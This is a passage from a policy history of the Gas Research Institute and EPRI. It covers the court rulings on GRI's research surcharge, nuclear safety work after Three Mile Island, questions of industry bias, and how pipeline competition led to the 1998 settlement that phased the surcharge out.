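| 3. New uses, mainly for new kinds of customer | Gas vehicles, using gas to cut pollution from other fuels | Almost entirely new customers | Rejected |

The industrial users wanted the court to reject all research that would increase demand for gas, but Wald refused. A better furnace might persuade more people to buy gas, but existing customers could still benefit overall if it saved them enough fuel. FERC expected Class 1 research to save consumers $2.437 billion while adding only 0.09 trillion cubic feet to demand.

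FERC expected the end-use research as a whole to increase gas demand by 1.1 trillion cubic feet, which would raise the price of gas by 15 cents per million British thermal units. Fuller pipelines would save 8.3 cents on transport and distribution, leaving a net increase of 6.7 cents. For the average household in the earlier table, that is about $8.60 a year, more than four times the $1.89 surcharge. The industrial users were right that the price effect could matter much more than the surcharge.

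FERC argued that GRI's supply research, on finding and producing gas, would cancel out this increase. The court rejected the comparison because FERC had counted the benefits of both the supply and end-use research but only the costs of the end-use research. The court had also told FERC to look at end-use research, which GRI ran as a separate programme.

### GRI's formula and the court's corrections

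GRI used the following formula to decide whether a project was worth paying for:

benefit-cost ratio = consumer savings ÷ (research costs + extra gas costs from new demand − transport and distribution savings)

It converted the future savings and gas costs into present values, meaning what they would be worth today. A ratio above 1 meant that a project's benefits exceeded its costs.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves consumers $60 million. New demand adds $30 million to the cost of gas, but fuller pipelines cut transport costs by $20 million. GRI subtracted the transport savings from the costs, so its benefit-cost ratio would be 60 ÷ (10 + 30 − 20), or 3. Adding them to the benefits instead would give 80 ÷ 40, or 2. GRI's method makes a worthwhile project look better, but it cannot raise a ratio from below 1 to above 1.

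The court found a more serious problem in the numerator, where GRI seemed to include the savings of people who would switch to gas. The 1989 ruling had told FERC to leave those savings out. If existing customers received 60 per cent of the savings in this example, the numerator would fall from $60 million to $36 million, and the ratio from 3 to 1.8.

In Class 2, this mistake did not change the result. More than half of the savings went to existing classes of customers, and the projects other than industrial refrigeration had ratios between 2.6 and 11.1. Even if FERC had halved the lowest of these ratios, it would still have been 1.3.

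GRI also calculated "net consumer benefits", the savings minus the extra cost of gas. This measure left out the cost of the research, but the court excused the omission because FERC had relied mainly on the ratio.

The mistakes mattered more for emission controls. One of these, reburning, uses gas burners above a boiler's main fire to burn off some of the pollution from another fuel. GRI expected the research to save $5.66 billion a year. Only 8 per cent of this, about $453 million, would go to existing classes of gas customers, but GRI said this was still more than they would pay for the research.

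GRI reached this conclusion by discounting the costs but not the benefits. It thought that companies would use the technology only if gas was cheap enough, so it reduced the expected cost of new demand by more than 80 per cent. Lower use would also have reduced the savings, and the same 80 per cent reduction would have cut the benefits from $453 million to about $91 million. The court told FERC that it could correct the mistake and reconsider the project, so emission controls might still have passed.

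### Why cleaner air did not count

GRI's own estimate showed that its industrial refrigeration project would cost customers more than it saved them. FERC approved the project anyway, citing lower transport costs and less air pollution. But GRI had already included the transport savings in its estimate, so FERC was counting them twice. The reduction in air pollution was the only remaining reason to approve the project.

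Wald held that FERC could count only benefits to "ratepayers qua ratepayers", meaning benefits people received as gas customers. Cleaner air did not count, because neighbours who heated with oil would breathe it too, and nobody in the case had argued that buying gas gave people any special benefit from cleaner air. The gas vehicle project failed for the same reason. FERC had found no measurable savings for existing customers and had relied mainly on a cleaner environment, along with more reliable energy supplies and a healthier gas industry.

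The court added that FERC had limited authority over environmental questions. FERC could consider them where it had relevant expertise, but the court saw little evidence that it was an expert on vehicle pollution.

The rule has a reasonable basis. Gas customers are not the whole public, and they pay according to how much gas they use, which has little to do with how much they benefit from clean air. If FERC could charge them for anything that helped society, the surcharge would work like a general tax that Congress had not voted on. But the rule excludes research whose benefits are large and widely spread, which is the kind that private companies are least likely to fund.

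Safety research can have the same problem. Suppose a project costs $10 million, saves gas customers $8 million and prevents $50 million of harm to people who live near pipelines but do not buy gas. Its total benefits are almost six times its cost, but it fails the court's test because customers get back less than they pay.

The answer could change if pipelines had to compensate their neighbours for accidents and could recover that money from customers, because fewer accidents would then mean lower gas bills. If the compensation covered all the harm, customers would save $58 million and the project would easily pass. Whether a regulator can charge customers for research that protects other people may therefore depend on who pays for the harm. The same would be true of an AI levy if it had to pass this test.

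The three rulings did not decide whether safety research met the test. Environment and safety was one of GRI's main research areas in 1981, but Colorado did not list that category among its objections, and the later cases were about end-use research. Much gas safety research would probably have passed, since people with gas in their homes have an interest in avoiding leaks and explosions. Research that mainly protected people who did not buy gas would have been harder to justify.

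### How Congress changed the test

Congress reversed part of the 1991 ruling within months. According to a note to *15 USC 717c-1*, a law of 17 August 1991 allowed FERC to approve GRI's research on gas vehicles and on using gas to control emissions from other fuels. It let FERC count environmental benefits and consider future ratepayers as well as existing ones.

Congress replaced this law in October 1992 with a slightly broader version, which was still in the US Code's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority to approve recovery of certain expenses* (2019). The new version covers GRI's research on gas for transport and on using gas to control pollution. Benefits to existing and future ratepayers, "including environmental benefits", must exceed all direct costs to those ratepayers. FERC must also ensure, as far as practicable, that other sources pay part of the cost. In 1987, the industrial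 users had wanted FERC to require such co-funding.

The law may also have made these projects easier to approve by mentioning only "direct costs". The court had told FERC to include the effect of new demand on gas prices. FERC could perhaps have read "direct costs" to exclude a general rise in those prices, though the wording is ambiguous.

Even under the new law, the benefits had to go to ratepayers. If half the people in a city bought gas, FERC could count the benefit of cleaner air to only that half. This was enough to help vehicle research, because many gas customers live in polluted cities. Counting benefits this way would do less for research that protected a small group of people who did not use gas.

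The exception was also narrow. It did not cover industrial refrigeration, even though FERC had cited cleaner air in that case too, and it did not mention safety. Other gas research still had to meet the 1989 test. GRI's vehicle research continued after the ruling against it, and GRI kept a natural gas vehicles unit until at least 1997. The 1992 law gave FERC a similar power over EPRI's research on electric vehicles.

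FERC also kept the court's test when it proposed a compulsory surcharge in 1997. The surcharge would apply to all gas carried by interstate pipelines, including those that were not GRI members. The money would pay only for "core" research, which FERC defined as research whose benefits were widely spread, went mainly to gas consumers, and were hard for companies to capture for themselves. GRI would still have to show that its programme complied with the court rulings.

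Safety research would have done well under this proposal. As examples of core research, FERC gave the $90 million of projects GRI had identified in 1997, which covered the environment, safety, basic research, and some work on energy efficiency and new gas supplies. It thought voluntary payments would probably be more suitable for research on vehicles and power generation, and for most commercial and industrial research.

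Commissioner Donald Santa supported asking for comments on the plan but doubted that FERC had justified it. GRI's surcharge dated from a time of price controls and heavy regulation, and he thought FERC should explain why customers still needed to pay for shared research before it imposed what he called a "tax" on all interstate gas. He also asked why gas research needed a federal surcharge when EPRI had never had one.

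FERC never adopted the proposal, because the industry and its customers agreed in 1998 to phase the surcharge out.

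## The safety research the institutes did, and who controlled it

Neither EPRI nor GRI was mainly a safety organisation. EPRI's 1985 annual report, published in EPRI Journal (1985), listed safety as one of five concerns, along with efficiency, reliability, economy and the environment, but EPRI's budget did not show safety separately. *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (EPRI Journal, 1993) divides two decades of spending into generation, delivery, end use, environment, and planning and exploratory research. GRI put safety and the environment under one heading.

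### How much went to safety

The best figures are for nuclear power, because a committee surveyed the main sponsors of American nuclear research in 1986. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* reports the results.

| Sponsor | Nuclear research | Amount for safety |
|---|---:|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 1986 | $108 million | All of it |
| Department of Energy, 1986 | $182 million | About $50 million, mostly for dealing with a damaged reactor and closing a test reactor |
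| EPRI's nuclear division, 1985 | $65 million | About a third |
| Groups of reactor owners, managed by EPRI, 1985 | $16 million | Not separated |

Most of the nuclear division's other work was meant mainly to make plants cheaper to run and to keep them running for more of the year, though it could also make them safer.

A third of $65 million is about $22 million. If EPRI's total budget was still near the $270 million it had expected for 1982, nuclear safety received about 8 per cent of it. That figure excludes research on line workers' safety and the health effects of pollution, so the share for safety in a broader sense was higher.

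The NRC, which regulates nuclear plants, spent about five times as much on safety research as EPRI did. It had spent far more in 1981, when its research budget was $209 million. Adjusted for inflation, EPRI's nuclear budget also fell, from $67.2 million in 1981 to $60.9 million in 1985, so EPRI did not make up for the NRC's cut.

For GRI, the nearest figure is the $90 million of "core" projects it identified in 1997, and safety received only part of that.

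### Three Mile Island and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated.

The same valve failure had happened at a Swiss plant in 1974 and at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, with the same misleading readings. Operators at both plants realised what was wrong in time. According to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), few people in the industry recognised how important these incidents were. Utilities had to report such events to the NRC, but the NRC was often slow to review the reports and pass on the lessons, and the utilities had no system of their own. The industry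 needed someone to read the reports and warn the other plants, a problem that more laboratory research would not have fixed.

Within days of the accident, utility executives met in Chicago and agreed that EPRI should investigate. EPRI's board approved the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC) on 3 May. Utilities paid for it through special contributions, separate from their dues, and its provisional budget for the rest of 1979 was $3.5 million. EPRI's president, Floyd Culler, told EPRI Journal (1979) that he had kept NSAC apart from the nuclear division so that it could work quickly, take an independent view and avoid draining the division's resources.

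NSAC was less independent of the industry as a whole. Many of its first 30 or so experts came from EPRI's nuclear division, and others came from utilities, equipment manufacturers, national laboratories and the navy. One project manager was on loan from Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island. Two utility committees guided the work, while outside experts in nuclear engineering, space and medicine reviewed it. NSAC would have been hard to staff any other way, since most people who understood commercial reactors worked for companies that built or ran them.

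NSAC first reconstructed the accident second by second from instrument charts and computer records instead of the operators' memories. It published 380 pages of findings in July 1979. John Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in a speech that year that NSAC had found about two dozen contributing factors, and that a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage (Selby, in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*). NSAC also gave its data to the president's commission on the accident, the NRC's inquiry and congressional investigators, so the results reached well beyond the companies that had paid for the work.

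It then started screening the incident reports that plants sent to the NRC, about 300 a month, for problems that could happen elsewhere. It sent warnings through an early electronic conferencing system called Notepad, which by June 1980 had more than 130 terminals at 42 utilities.

In February 1980, some instruments at the Crystal River plant in Florida lost power. The reactor shut down and 43,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water spilled inside the containment building. NSAC helped send a team of engineers, and their report went to other utilities that might have the same fault, which nobody had done effectively after Davis-Besse.

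### Who could make plants change

The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident. NSAC studied equipment and plant design, while INPO set standards for training and managing the people who ran the plants. INPO also planned to send teams to evaluate each plant about once a year. EPRI's nuclear division remained responsible for new research. When the NRC ordered tests of relief and safety valves, for example, NSAC drew up the initial plan and the nuclear division ran the tests with utilities and manufacturers.

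Utilities funded INPO's $11 million budget for 1980, each paying according to the size of its nuclear programme. The National Academies noted that INPO "disclaims conducting research". However, INPO did run a database of equipment failures, which engineers used to look for warning signs and calculate risks. The database cost about $1.4 million a year.

INPO also had a way to pressure utilities. Selby expected that they would have to join INPO to get a new kind of nuclear insurance. NSAC could show that a valve was likely to stick, but it had no similar way to make a plant replace the valve.

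By mid-1980, plants were installing instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, and they had added meters to warn of a loss of cooling water. Each plant also had a technical adviser to help the operators in an emergency, and operators received more training. NSAC's analysis contributed to many of these changes, but the NRC was also demanding changes and setting deadlines. It is hard to say how many changes the utilities would have made because of NSAC's research alone.

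NSAC also helped the utilities argue about regulation. Culler warned against inventing "real solutions to imaginary problems". The NRC had proposed more than 200 new safety requirements, and NSAC worked with trade groups and manufacturers to rank them by how much they would improve safety. When the NRC worried that a steam pipe might suddenly break and damage electrical equipment, NSAC and EPRI presented data showing that such pipes would leak gradually, leaving time to shut down the reactor.

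Setting priorities made sense for safety, because plants had a limited number of engineers. But dropping a requirement also saved money for the companies that funded NSAC. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a critical account, argues that the industry became better organised to head off tougher government action. EPRI had been founded for much the same reason.

In June 1980, before anyone had been able to look inside the reactor, EPRI Journal described the accident as "not as perilous an event as it once seemed". The same issue admitted that nobody yet knew how badly the core was damaged. Engineers later found that about half of it had melted. The steel vessel around the core had held, which is consistent with NSAC's view that the plant had kept the public reasonably safe. Still, the magazine's description was very reassuring given how little anyone knew about the damage at the time.

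### Cracked pipes and earthquakes

EPRI began working on reactor materials before the accident. In one common type of reactor, the thin tubes in the steam generators were corroding. These tubes separate radioactive water from the clean water that becomes steam. In another type, cooling pipes were cracking because the metal was under tension in corrosive water, a problem called stress corrosion cracking.

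Not every EPRI member owned these reactors, so the owners formed groups to pay for the research. They raised the money separately from EPRI's general funds and set the agenda, while EPRI managed the work. The groups were also open to reactor manufacturers and to foreign utilities, which could not join EPRI at that time. In 1985 the owners groups spent nearly $9 million on steam generators and about $4.2 million on boiling water reactors, which together made up about four-fifths of their spending. EPRI also opened a centre in 1980 where utility staff could learn to inspect equipment for hidden flaws.

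Commonwealth Edison, a large Illinois utility, was studying whether adding hydrogen to the cooling water would stop cracks from growing. Most American boiling water reactors later adopted this treatment. Pooled research is easiest to fund when a fault threatens income as well as safety. Utilities had a strong commercial reason to support such work because cracked pipes can force a reactor to shut down for expensive repairs.

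Earthquake research was a smaller effort, with about $1.45 million coming from the owners' seismic group in 1985. It included a study of how often strong shaking was likely at plants in the central and eastern United States. A parallel study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the NRC produced considerably higher estimates for many sites. The lower estimates suited the utilities, which would have to pay for strengthening their plants.

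EPRI, the NRC and the Department of Energy responded by sponsoring a panel under Robert Budnitz. In 1997 the panel concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural, such as how to combine the views of experts who disagreed, and it recommended a common procedure. The three organisations later sponsored a shared model of earthquake sources for the region. The original disagreement would have been hard to notice if the NRC had relied on the utilities' study alone, though it does not prove that the study was biased.

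### A safety formula for gas pipelines

GRI's pipeline research produced a formula that is now part of federal safety rules. In 2000, while the surcharge was being phased out, Mark Stephens of the Canadian engineering company C-FER worked out for GRI how far from a ruptured gas pipeline the fire would endanger people:

r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

Here r is the distance in feet, p is the pipe's maximum operating pressure in pounds per square inch, and d is its diameter in inches. Stephens chose a level of heat at which a person who takes about 30 seconds to reach shelter has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying. For a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 pounds per square inch, the distance is about 655 feet.

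Federal rules from 2003 use this distance to decide which stretches of pipe need the most attention. Under one method, the company draws a circle around each point on the pipeline, with this distance as the radius. If a circle contains at least 20 buildings that people occupy, or a place such as a school or hospital, the company must assess the pipe there, generally at least every seven years.

The benefits go to people who live near pipelines, whether or not they buy gas. The 1991 court ruling showed that such benefits could be hard to count when FERC decided what gas customers should fund. The pipeline companies also had money at stake, because a number smaller than 0.69 would have shrunk every circle and left them less pipe to inspect. Stephens set out his reasoning in the report, so regulators and outside engineers could check it.

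### Who chose the research

Utilities had more control over what EPRI studied than over what its contractors found. *Industry self-regulation*, a 1985 EPRI paper, explains that committees of utility managers reviewed every project. By 1997, votes on EPRI's board also depended on money. According to the National Academies, a company's vote counted for more on topics where it participated more in the research.

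Culler wanted to protect long-term research, but during the 1980s utilities kept bringing EPRI urgent problems. "How can we say no?" he asked colleagues who objected. "These are our clients." Larry Papay, a former utility executive who had helped advise EPRI from the start, later said that EPRI had consciously decided to sacrifice longer-term work (EPRI Journal).

Outside advisers, such as EPRI's Advisory Council and the experts who reviewed NSAC's work, had less influence. Chauncey Starr had tried to protect EPRI's independence by insisting on a free hand for his first five years as president. He also kept its headquarters away from Washington so that politics would not damage its scientific reputation.

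EPRI also had a rule that it did not negotiate with the NRC on behalf of utilities, according to its 1985 paper. A utility or industry committee argued the case, and EPRI supplied the technical evidence. The distinction is useful, but NSAC had blurred it. NSAC's original tasks included responding to NRC actions, and in 1980 EPRI Journal called commenting on new rules perhaps one of NSAC's most important functions.

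The NRC seems to have found the relationship useful. After its staff met EPRI in 1986, its executive director praised the joint funding of nuclear research as economical and effective (Stello (1986), in *Meeting with Electric Power Research Institute Nuclear Power Programs*). The NRC had lost half its research budget in five years, so it had good reason to welcome data from others.

### Was the research biased?

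Critics had the most reason to be suspicious when EPRI studied harm that its own members might be causing, such as acid rain. Coal-fired power plants release much of the sulphur that causes acid rain.

EPRI studied three Adirondack lakes in New York that differed in acidity. Ralph Perhac, who worked on EPRI's environmental research, concluded that something other than rain must explain the difference. The journalist Robert Boyle criticised the utilities' position in *Sports Illustrated* in 1981 and pointed out that the lakes differed in their ability to neutralise acid.

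These two accounts are compatible. Soil can explain why one lake turns acidic and another does not, even if the acid comes from the rain. But a reader who heard only about the soil might conclude that cutting pollution from power plants would achieve little, even if EPRI's measurements were sound. Using a national survey, Lawrence Baker and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1991 that acid from the air was the main source of acidity in about three-quarters of the acidic lakes they studied.

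EPRI's record on magnetic fields is better evidence of independence. Some early studies had linked the fields around power lines to childhood leukaemia, and critics such as the journalist Paul Brodeur accused utilities of playing down the danger. EPRI paid university researchers to investigate. In 1991, Stephanie London and colleagues found roughly twice the risk of leukaemia among Los Angeles children whose homes were near the heaviest wiring, but no clear link with the fields they measured. In 1995, David Savitz and Dana Loomis found more deaths from brain cancer among the most exposed utility workers, but no similar increase in leukaemia. Neither study settled whether the fields were harmful, but both reported results that utilities would not have wanted.

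On climate change, the most detailed criticism comes from a report by the Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against what it sees as misinformation from utilities and fossil fuel companies. *Utilities Knew* (Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz, 2017) accuses the industry of decades of deception, but much of its evidence supports EPRI's research. A senior EPRI official warned Congress in 1977 that the world might one day need to limit its use of fossil fuels. From 1982, EPRI helped to pay for Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and in 1988 it acknowledged a growing scientific consensus that the greenhouse effect was real.

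Other parts of the industry ran the campaigns to cast doubt on this science. In 1991, the trade association EEI and the utility Southern Company led an advertising campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Six years earlier, Southern and EPRI had co-hosted a conference session on the effects of rising carbon dioxide. Anderson and colleagues relied mostly on published documents and acknowledge that they could not see much of what utility officials said privately before 1988. Their evidence is stronger on what the industry knew than on why individual companies acted as they did.

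EPRI generally answers doubts about its independence by saying that its work is "rooted in independence and objectivity", as it did in *Fifty Years of R&D Achievements* (2022). It hired outside researchers, which gives the claim some support, at least where they could publish. But EPRI could not make its members act on the results or stop them from paying another organisation to dispute the science.

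### Measuring the benefits

Most claims about the value of the research came from people with a stake in it. EPRI assessed its own benefits with 25 member utilities in the 1980s, and GRI produced the estimates that the courts corrected. The National Academies reported that the benefits of both institutes' research compared well with the costs, for projects that companies used and for whole programmes, but gave no figures in the chapter on EPRI. That chapter drew on interviews with EPRI managers by Edwin Zebroski, apparently the same person who had been NSAC's first director.

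Counting only the projects that companies used can make research look much better than it is. Suppose an institute spends $1 million on each of ten projects. Utilities adopt two of them, and each saves $8 million. The successful projects return $8 for every dollar spent, but the programme as a whole returns only $1.60.

Safety benefits are harder to measure because they consist of accidents that did not happen. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest* cites an EPRI study that found American plants nearly 100 times safer than the NRC's goals required. Even if that figure is right, regulation, better training and INPO's inspections also made plants safer, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much research contributed.

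Accident records don't help much either. Suppose 100 reactors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and research halves that risk. Over ten years, the chance of no accident rises from about 37 per cent to about 61 per cent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the research had worked.

Evaluators can measure some of the steps that lead to safer plants, such as how quickly a warning about a faulty valve reaches other utilities and how many act on it. After the incident at Davis-Besse, the industry had more than a year to get such a warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

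## How competition between pipelines ended the gas surcharge

In 1991, FERC let United Gas Pipe Line stop collecting GRI's surcharge because United had to compete with intrastate pipelines that did not charge it. The surcharge, at 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet, was no higher than it had been in 1988, but the gas transport business had changed. By the end of 2004, no pipeline was collecting the surcharge.

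### Pipelines become carriers

Pipelines used to buy gas from producers and sell it to local distributors in a package with transport and storage. GAO (1993) describes how Congress and FERC ended this arrangement. Congress removed price controls on gas at the well, which let producers compete on price. In 1985, FERC issued Order 436, which allowed distributors to buy gas directly from producers and pay a pipeline only to carry it. Pipelines still had an advantage as sellers because they could combine gas, storage and transport into a more reliable service. FERC tried to remove this advantage with Order 636, which required pipelines to offer each service separately by the winter of 1993.

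Once buyers could choose their gas supplier, some could also choose their pipeline. FERC still set a maximum price for transport because pipelines had a monopoly over many of their customers. But a pipeline could charge less to keep a customer who had alternatives, and GAO found that such discounts had become common.

Households seldom benefited. Their local distributors needed "firm" service, which guarantees delivery on the coldest days, and many had only one practical supplier. The industry called such customers captive. A fertiliser or glass factory could often take "interruptible" service, which a pipeline can cut off when it is busy, because the factory could burn another fuel. If gas became too expensive, the factory might switch fuels permanently or move away.

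GRI's funding trouble began before Order 636 took effect, so Order 436 and the end of price controls probably did the early damage. According to Crow, Ronald Kuehn, who ran the pipeline company Sonat and chaired the pipelines' trade association, said in early 1992 that the surcharge had worked well until three or four years before.

### What a discount did to the surcharge

Suppose a pipeline's maximum rate is 30 cents per thousand cubic feet, and the surcharge brings the total to 31.51 cents. A factory can get its energy elsewhere for the equivalent of 30 cents, so the pipeline cuts its total price to 30 cents, leaving a shortfall of 1.51 cents that someone has to absorb.

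Under GRI's original rule, the pipeline still owes its set share of GRI's costs, so it sends GRI 1.51 cents and keeps 28.49. Under a rule FERC adopted later, a discount comes out of the surcharge first, so the pipeline keeps the full 30 cents and GRI gets nothing. The table shows the result at several prices, in cents per thousand cubic feet.

| Customer pays | Set share: pipeline keeps | Set share: GRI receives | Discount first: pipeline keeps | Discount first: GRI receives |
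|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 31.51 | 30.00 | 1.51 | 30.00 | 1.51 |
| 31.00 | 29.49 | 1.51 | 30.00 | 1.00 |
| 30.00 | 28.49 | 1.51 | 30.00 | 0 |
| 27.00 | 25.49 | 1.51 | 27.00 | 0 |

If the pipeline delivers 200 billion cubic feet a year at 30 cents, the set-share rule costs its shareholders about $3 million. The pipeline cannot recover that loss from its captive customers, at least until its next rate case, because they already pay the maximum rate. It can avoid the loss by leaving GRI, and its customers can still buy the better furnaces that GRI's research produces.

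The discount-first rule gives the pipeline no reason to leave, but it reduces GRI's revenue. If a quarter of the gas goes to customers who pay 30 cents or less, GRI has to raise the charge on the rest from 1.51 to 2.01 cents to collect the same amount. If half the gas does, the charge has to double to 3.02 cents. Captive customers have good reason to complain that they are paying for research that also benefits their neighbours' factories.

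Whether shareholders really paid under the old rule was disputed. The D.C. Circuit observed that the answer depends on how readily customers cut their gas use when the price rises, and that pipelines are more likely to bear the charge in a more competitive market. It also depends on the competitor. Oil dealers and intrastate pipelines owed GRI nothing, so an interstate pipeline had to absorb the charge to match their prices. Two GRI members competed on equal terms, but each owed a fixed sum for the year that did not rise when it won another customer, so neither had much reason to allow for the surcharge when deciding how far to cut its price.

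### Pipelines threaten to leave

ANR Pipeline asked FERC in February 1992 to let it drop the surcharge too. It applauded GRI's research but said competition had forced it to discount. ANR and other pipelines argued that the surcharge was supposed to make consumers pay for research that benefited them, but that discounting had made stockholders pay instead.

GRI responded within weeks. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI Proposes New R&D Surcharge Tied to Market* (1992), it proposed that wherever a local distributor was involved, the pipeline would bill the distributor for the surcharge separately from transport. The pipeline would keep the money in a separate account and pass it to GRI, so it could cut its own price without changing the research charge. GRI expected this to raise about $190 million a year and said that ANR had agreed to come back.

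Later that year, FERC approved a more complicated design. The resignations of United and ANR were due to take effect in January 1993, and many other pipelines were threatening to follow. For 1993, GRI would raise three-quarters of its money through the old charge on each unit of gas, but pipelines that gave customers discounts could now take them out of that charge first. A survey of pipelines suggested that this would leave GRI $43 million short. GRI planned to collect the remaining quarter through a new charge on the fees that firm customers paid to reserve space in a pipeline. These customers paid the fees whether or not they used the space, and most could not demand a discount.

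A 1993 settlement extended this approach to 1994 and 1995. It split the funding about equally between charges on gas delivered and charges on capacity reserved. Small customers paid a single charge of 2 cents per dekatherm, the energy in roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas. The judge who oversaw the talks called the deal a "true compromise" between parties who wanted to charge only for deliveries and those who wanted to charge only for reservations.

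The cost to captive customers was considerable. FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997) gives the charges in force by then: 0.88 cents for each dekatherm delivered, plus 16 cents a month for each dekatherm of daily capacity that a customer reserved but used unevenly over the year. Suppose a distributor reserves 100,000 dekatherms a day for cold weather and uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. It pays:

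- $192,000 a year for the reservation (100,000 × $0.16 × 12)
- about $128,000 for the 14.6 million dekatherms delivered

That makes about 2.2 cents per dekatherm. A factory taking the same amount of gas on interruptible service would pay only the 0.88 cents, or nothing if its discount was large enough.

### What the 1994 appeal decided

California's utility commission and Ohio's consumer counsel challenged both the 1993 arrangement and the settlement. They argued that FERC was discriminating against captive customers and had accepted the pipelines' claim about shareholders without evidence. They said FERC should have kept the uniform charge and dealt with any resignations when they happened.

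The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in 1994. Judge Silberman, who had also written the 1989 ruling on GRI, thought it hardly mattered whether shareholders were really paying. FERC had to respond if pipelines were about to leave, whatever their reason. The court would not second-guess FERC's forecast when two pipelines had already left. Silberman wrote of "the loaded gun the pipelines were pointing at GRI", and held that FERC could reasonably conclude that captive customers would be better off paying a larger share than losing the research.

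The ruling therefore allowed FERC to shift costs onto captive customers to keep GRI's membership together. The court did not have to decide whether FERC could force pipelines to contribute, because the two state agencies never claimed that it could. The agencies also did not question the value of GRI's research.

Silberman suggested in a footnote that the choice might not make much difference, since GRI would lose the money from discounted gas either way. But a pipeline that left would also stop collecting from its captive customers. In the earlier example, if half of a pipeline's gas is discounted, GRI keeps half of its income from that pipeline under the discount-first rule and loses all of it if the pipeline resigns.

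The new rules delayed the end of the surcharge, but GRI's approved budget still fell from $200 million in 1992 to $170.4 million in 1997. At least one more pipeline, Koch Gateway, wanted to resign, although the discount-first rule had removed the original financial reason for leaving.

### The charge that no customer could avoid

In December 1996, GRI proposed yet another funding design, with one charge on pipelines' customers and another on local distributors. State consumer advocates objected strongly. In May 1997 their national association, NASUCA, passed a resolution, *Urging the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission To Reject Any Proposed Funding Proposal*, complaining that households and small businesses would pay most of the cost while producers, pipelines and large customers shared the benefits. It wanted GRI to rely on voluntary members, as EPRI did.

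FERC had held a conference in March on what to do. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board speaking for himself, warned that voluntary funding left GRI open to free riding. Leslie Enoch, speaking for city-owned gas utilities, said that payments for research shouldn't depend on whether a customer got a discount, because the benefits didn't.

FERC largely agreed. It described GRI's funding as "less broad-based and less stable than ever", and at the end of April it proposed the compulsory charge for core research. No pipeline would have been able to discount the charge or escape it by leaving GRI. In estimating the extra paperwork, FERC counted 88 companies outside GRI that would have to start filing.

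A charge of about 0.55 cents per thousand cubic feet, roughly a third of the 1992 charge, would have raised the $90 million for GRI's 1997 core projects if pipelines had collected it on the 16.5 trillion cubic feet that GRI estimated for the whole system in 1989.

FERC's proposal would have put all interstate pipelines on equal terms with one another, but not with oil dealers or intrastate pipelines. In the earlier example, the pipeline would still have to match a price of 30 cents, and after sending GRI 0.55 cents it would keep 29.45. Its shareholders would lose less than under the original rule, but the company could no longer avoid the loss by resigning from GRI, and pipelines would lose the bargaining power that the option to resign had given them.

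In August 1997, before FERC could finish the rule, GRI's board adopted an alternative from the pipelines' trade association that would make all funding voluntary from 2003. Other parts of the industry had not taken part in the negotiations, so FERC sent the matter to a settlement judge instead of approving the plan straight away. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reported that opposition to the permanent charge had forced the parties to negotiate.

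GRI may have preferred a few years of reliable income to a permanent charge that might never come. FERC would have had to defend the new rule against several groups of objectors, and Commissioner Santa already had doubts about it.

### The 1998 settlement

The parties signed a settlement in January 1998, and FERC approved it on 29 April. The settlement gave GRI seven more years of surcharges in exchange for an end date.

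| Year | Research budget | What it could pay for |
|---|---:|---|
| 1998 | $164 million | Core and other projects |
| 1999 | $132 million | Core and other projects |
| 2000 | $98 million | Core and other projects |
| 2001 | $70 million | Core projects only |
| 2002 | $60 million | Core projects only |
| 2003 | $60 million | Core projects only |
| 2004 | $60 million | Core projects only |

Funding for core research fell much less than funding for other projects. In 1999, GRI had $77.1 million for 42 core projects and $54.9 million for 28 projects aimed at particular activities or markets, according to the Federal Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Natural Gas Regulation* (1999). Two years later, the surcharge no longer paid for the second group. Safety projects could qualify as core if they mainly benefited gas consumers, so the settlement gave them some protection until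 the funding ended.

The charges fell along with the budget. These are the amounts GRI proposed for each year:

| Charge | 1998 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each dekatherm delivered | 0.88 cents | 0.72 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Monthly reservation charge, steady users | 26 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Monthly reservation charge, uneven users | 16 cents | 12.3 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Small customers, each dekatherm | 2 cents | 1.6 cents | 0.6 cents |

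The figures for 2000 come from FERC (1999), and those for 2004 from FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (2003).

Pipelines could still take discounts out of the surcharge first, but nearly all had to remain GRI members until the end of 2004. They could also add a box to their bills for customers who wanted to give GRI more. FERC (1998) lists ANR, which had tried to leave GRI six years earlier, among the pipelines that set up a way to collect these voluntary payments.

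Pipelines, producers, consumer groups and many local distributors supported the deal. Some East Coast distributors opposed it because pipelines would discount the charge in some regions but not in theirs, and because they thought seven years was too long. FERC replied that no party had got everything it wanted.

The yearly budgets add up to $644 million, but other accounts give larger totals. In 2004 the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association that wanted the surcharge to end, said GRI had recovered $688 million under the settlement. The Federal Energy Bar Association had expected pipelines to collect more than $700 million.

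Most likely, the smaller total covers new research commitments and the larger ones cover money collected. GRI's commitments in a given year could differ considerably from its spending. For 2000 it planned to commit $98 million to research but to pay out $135 million, including $22.3 million for administration and, presumably, bills for projects it had started earlier. The settlement also limited how much GRI could collect in total, and $688 million may have been that limit. This could account for the $44 million difference, but FERC repeated the Fertilizer Institute's figure in its 2004 order without explaining where it came from.

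### Was competition really to blame?

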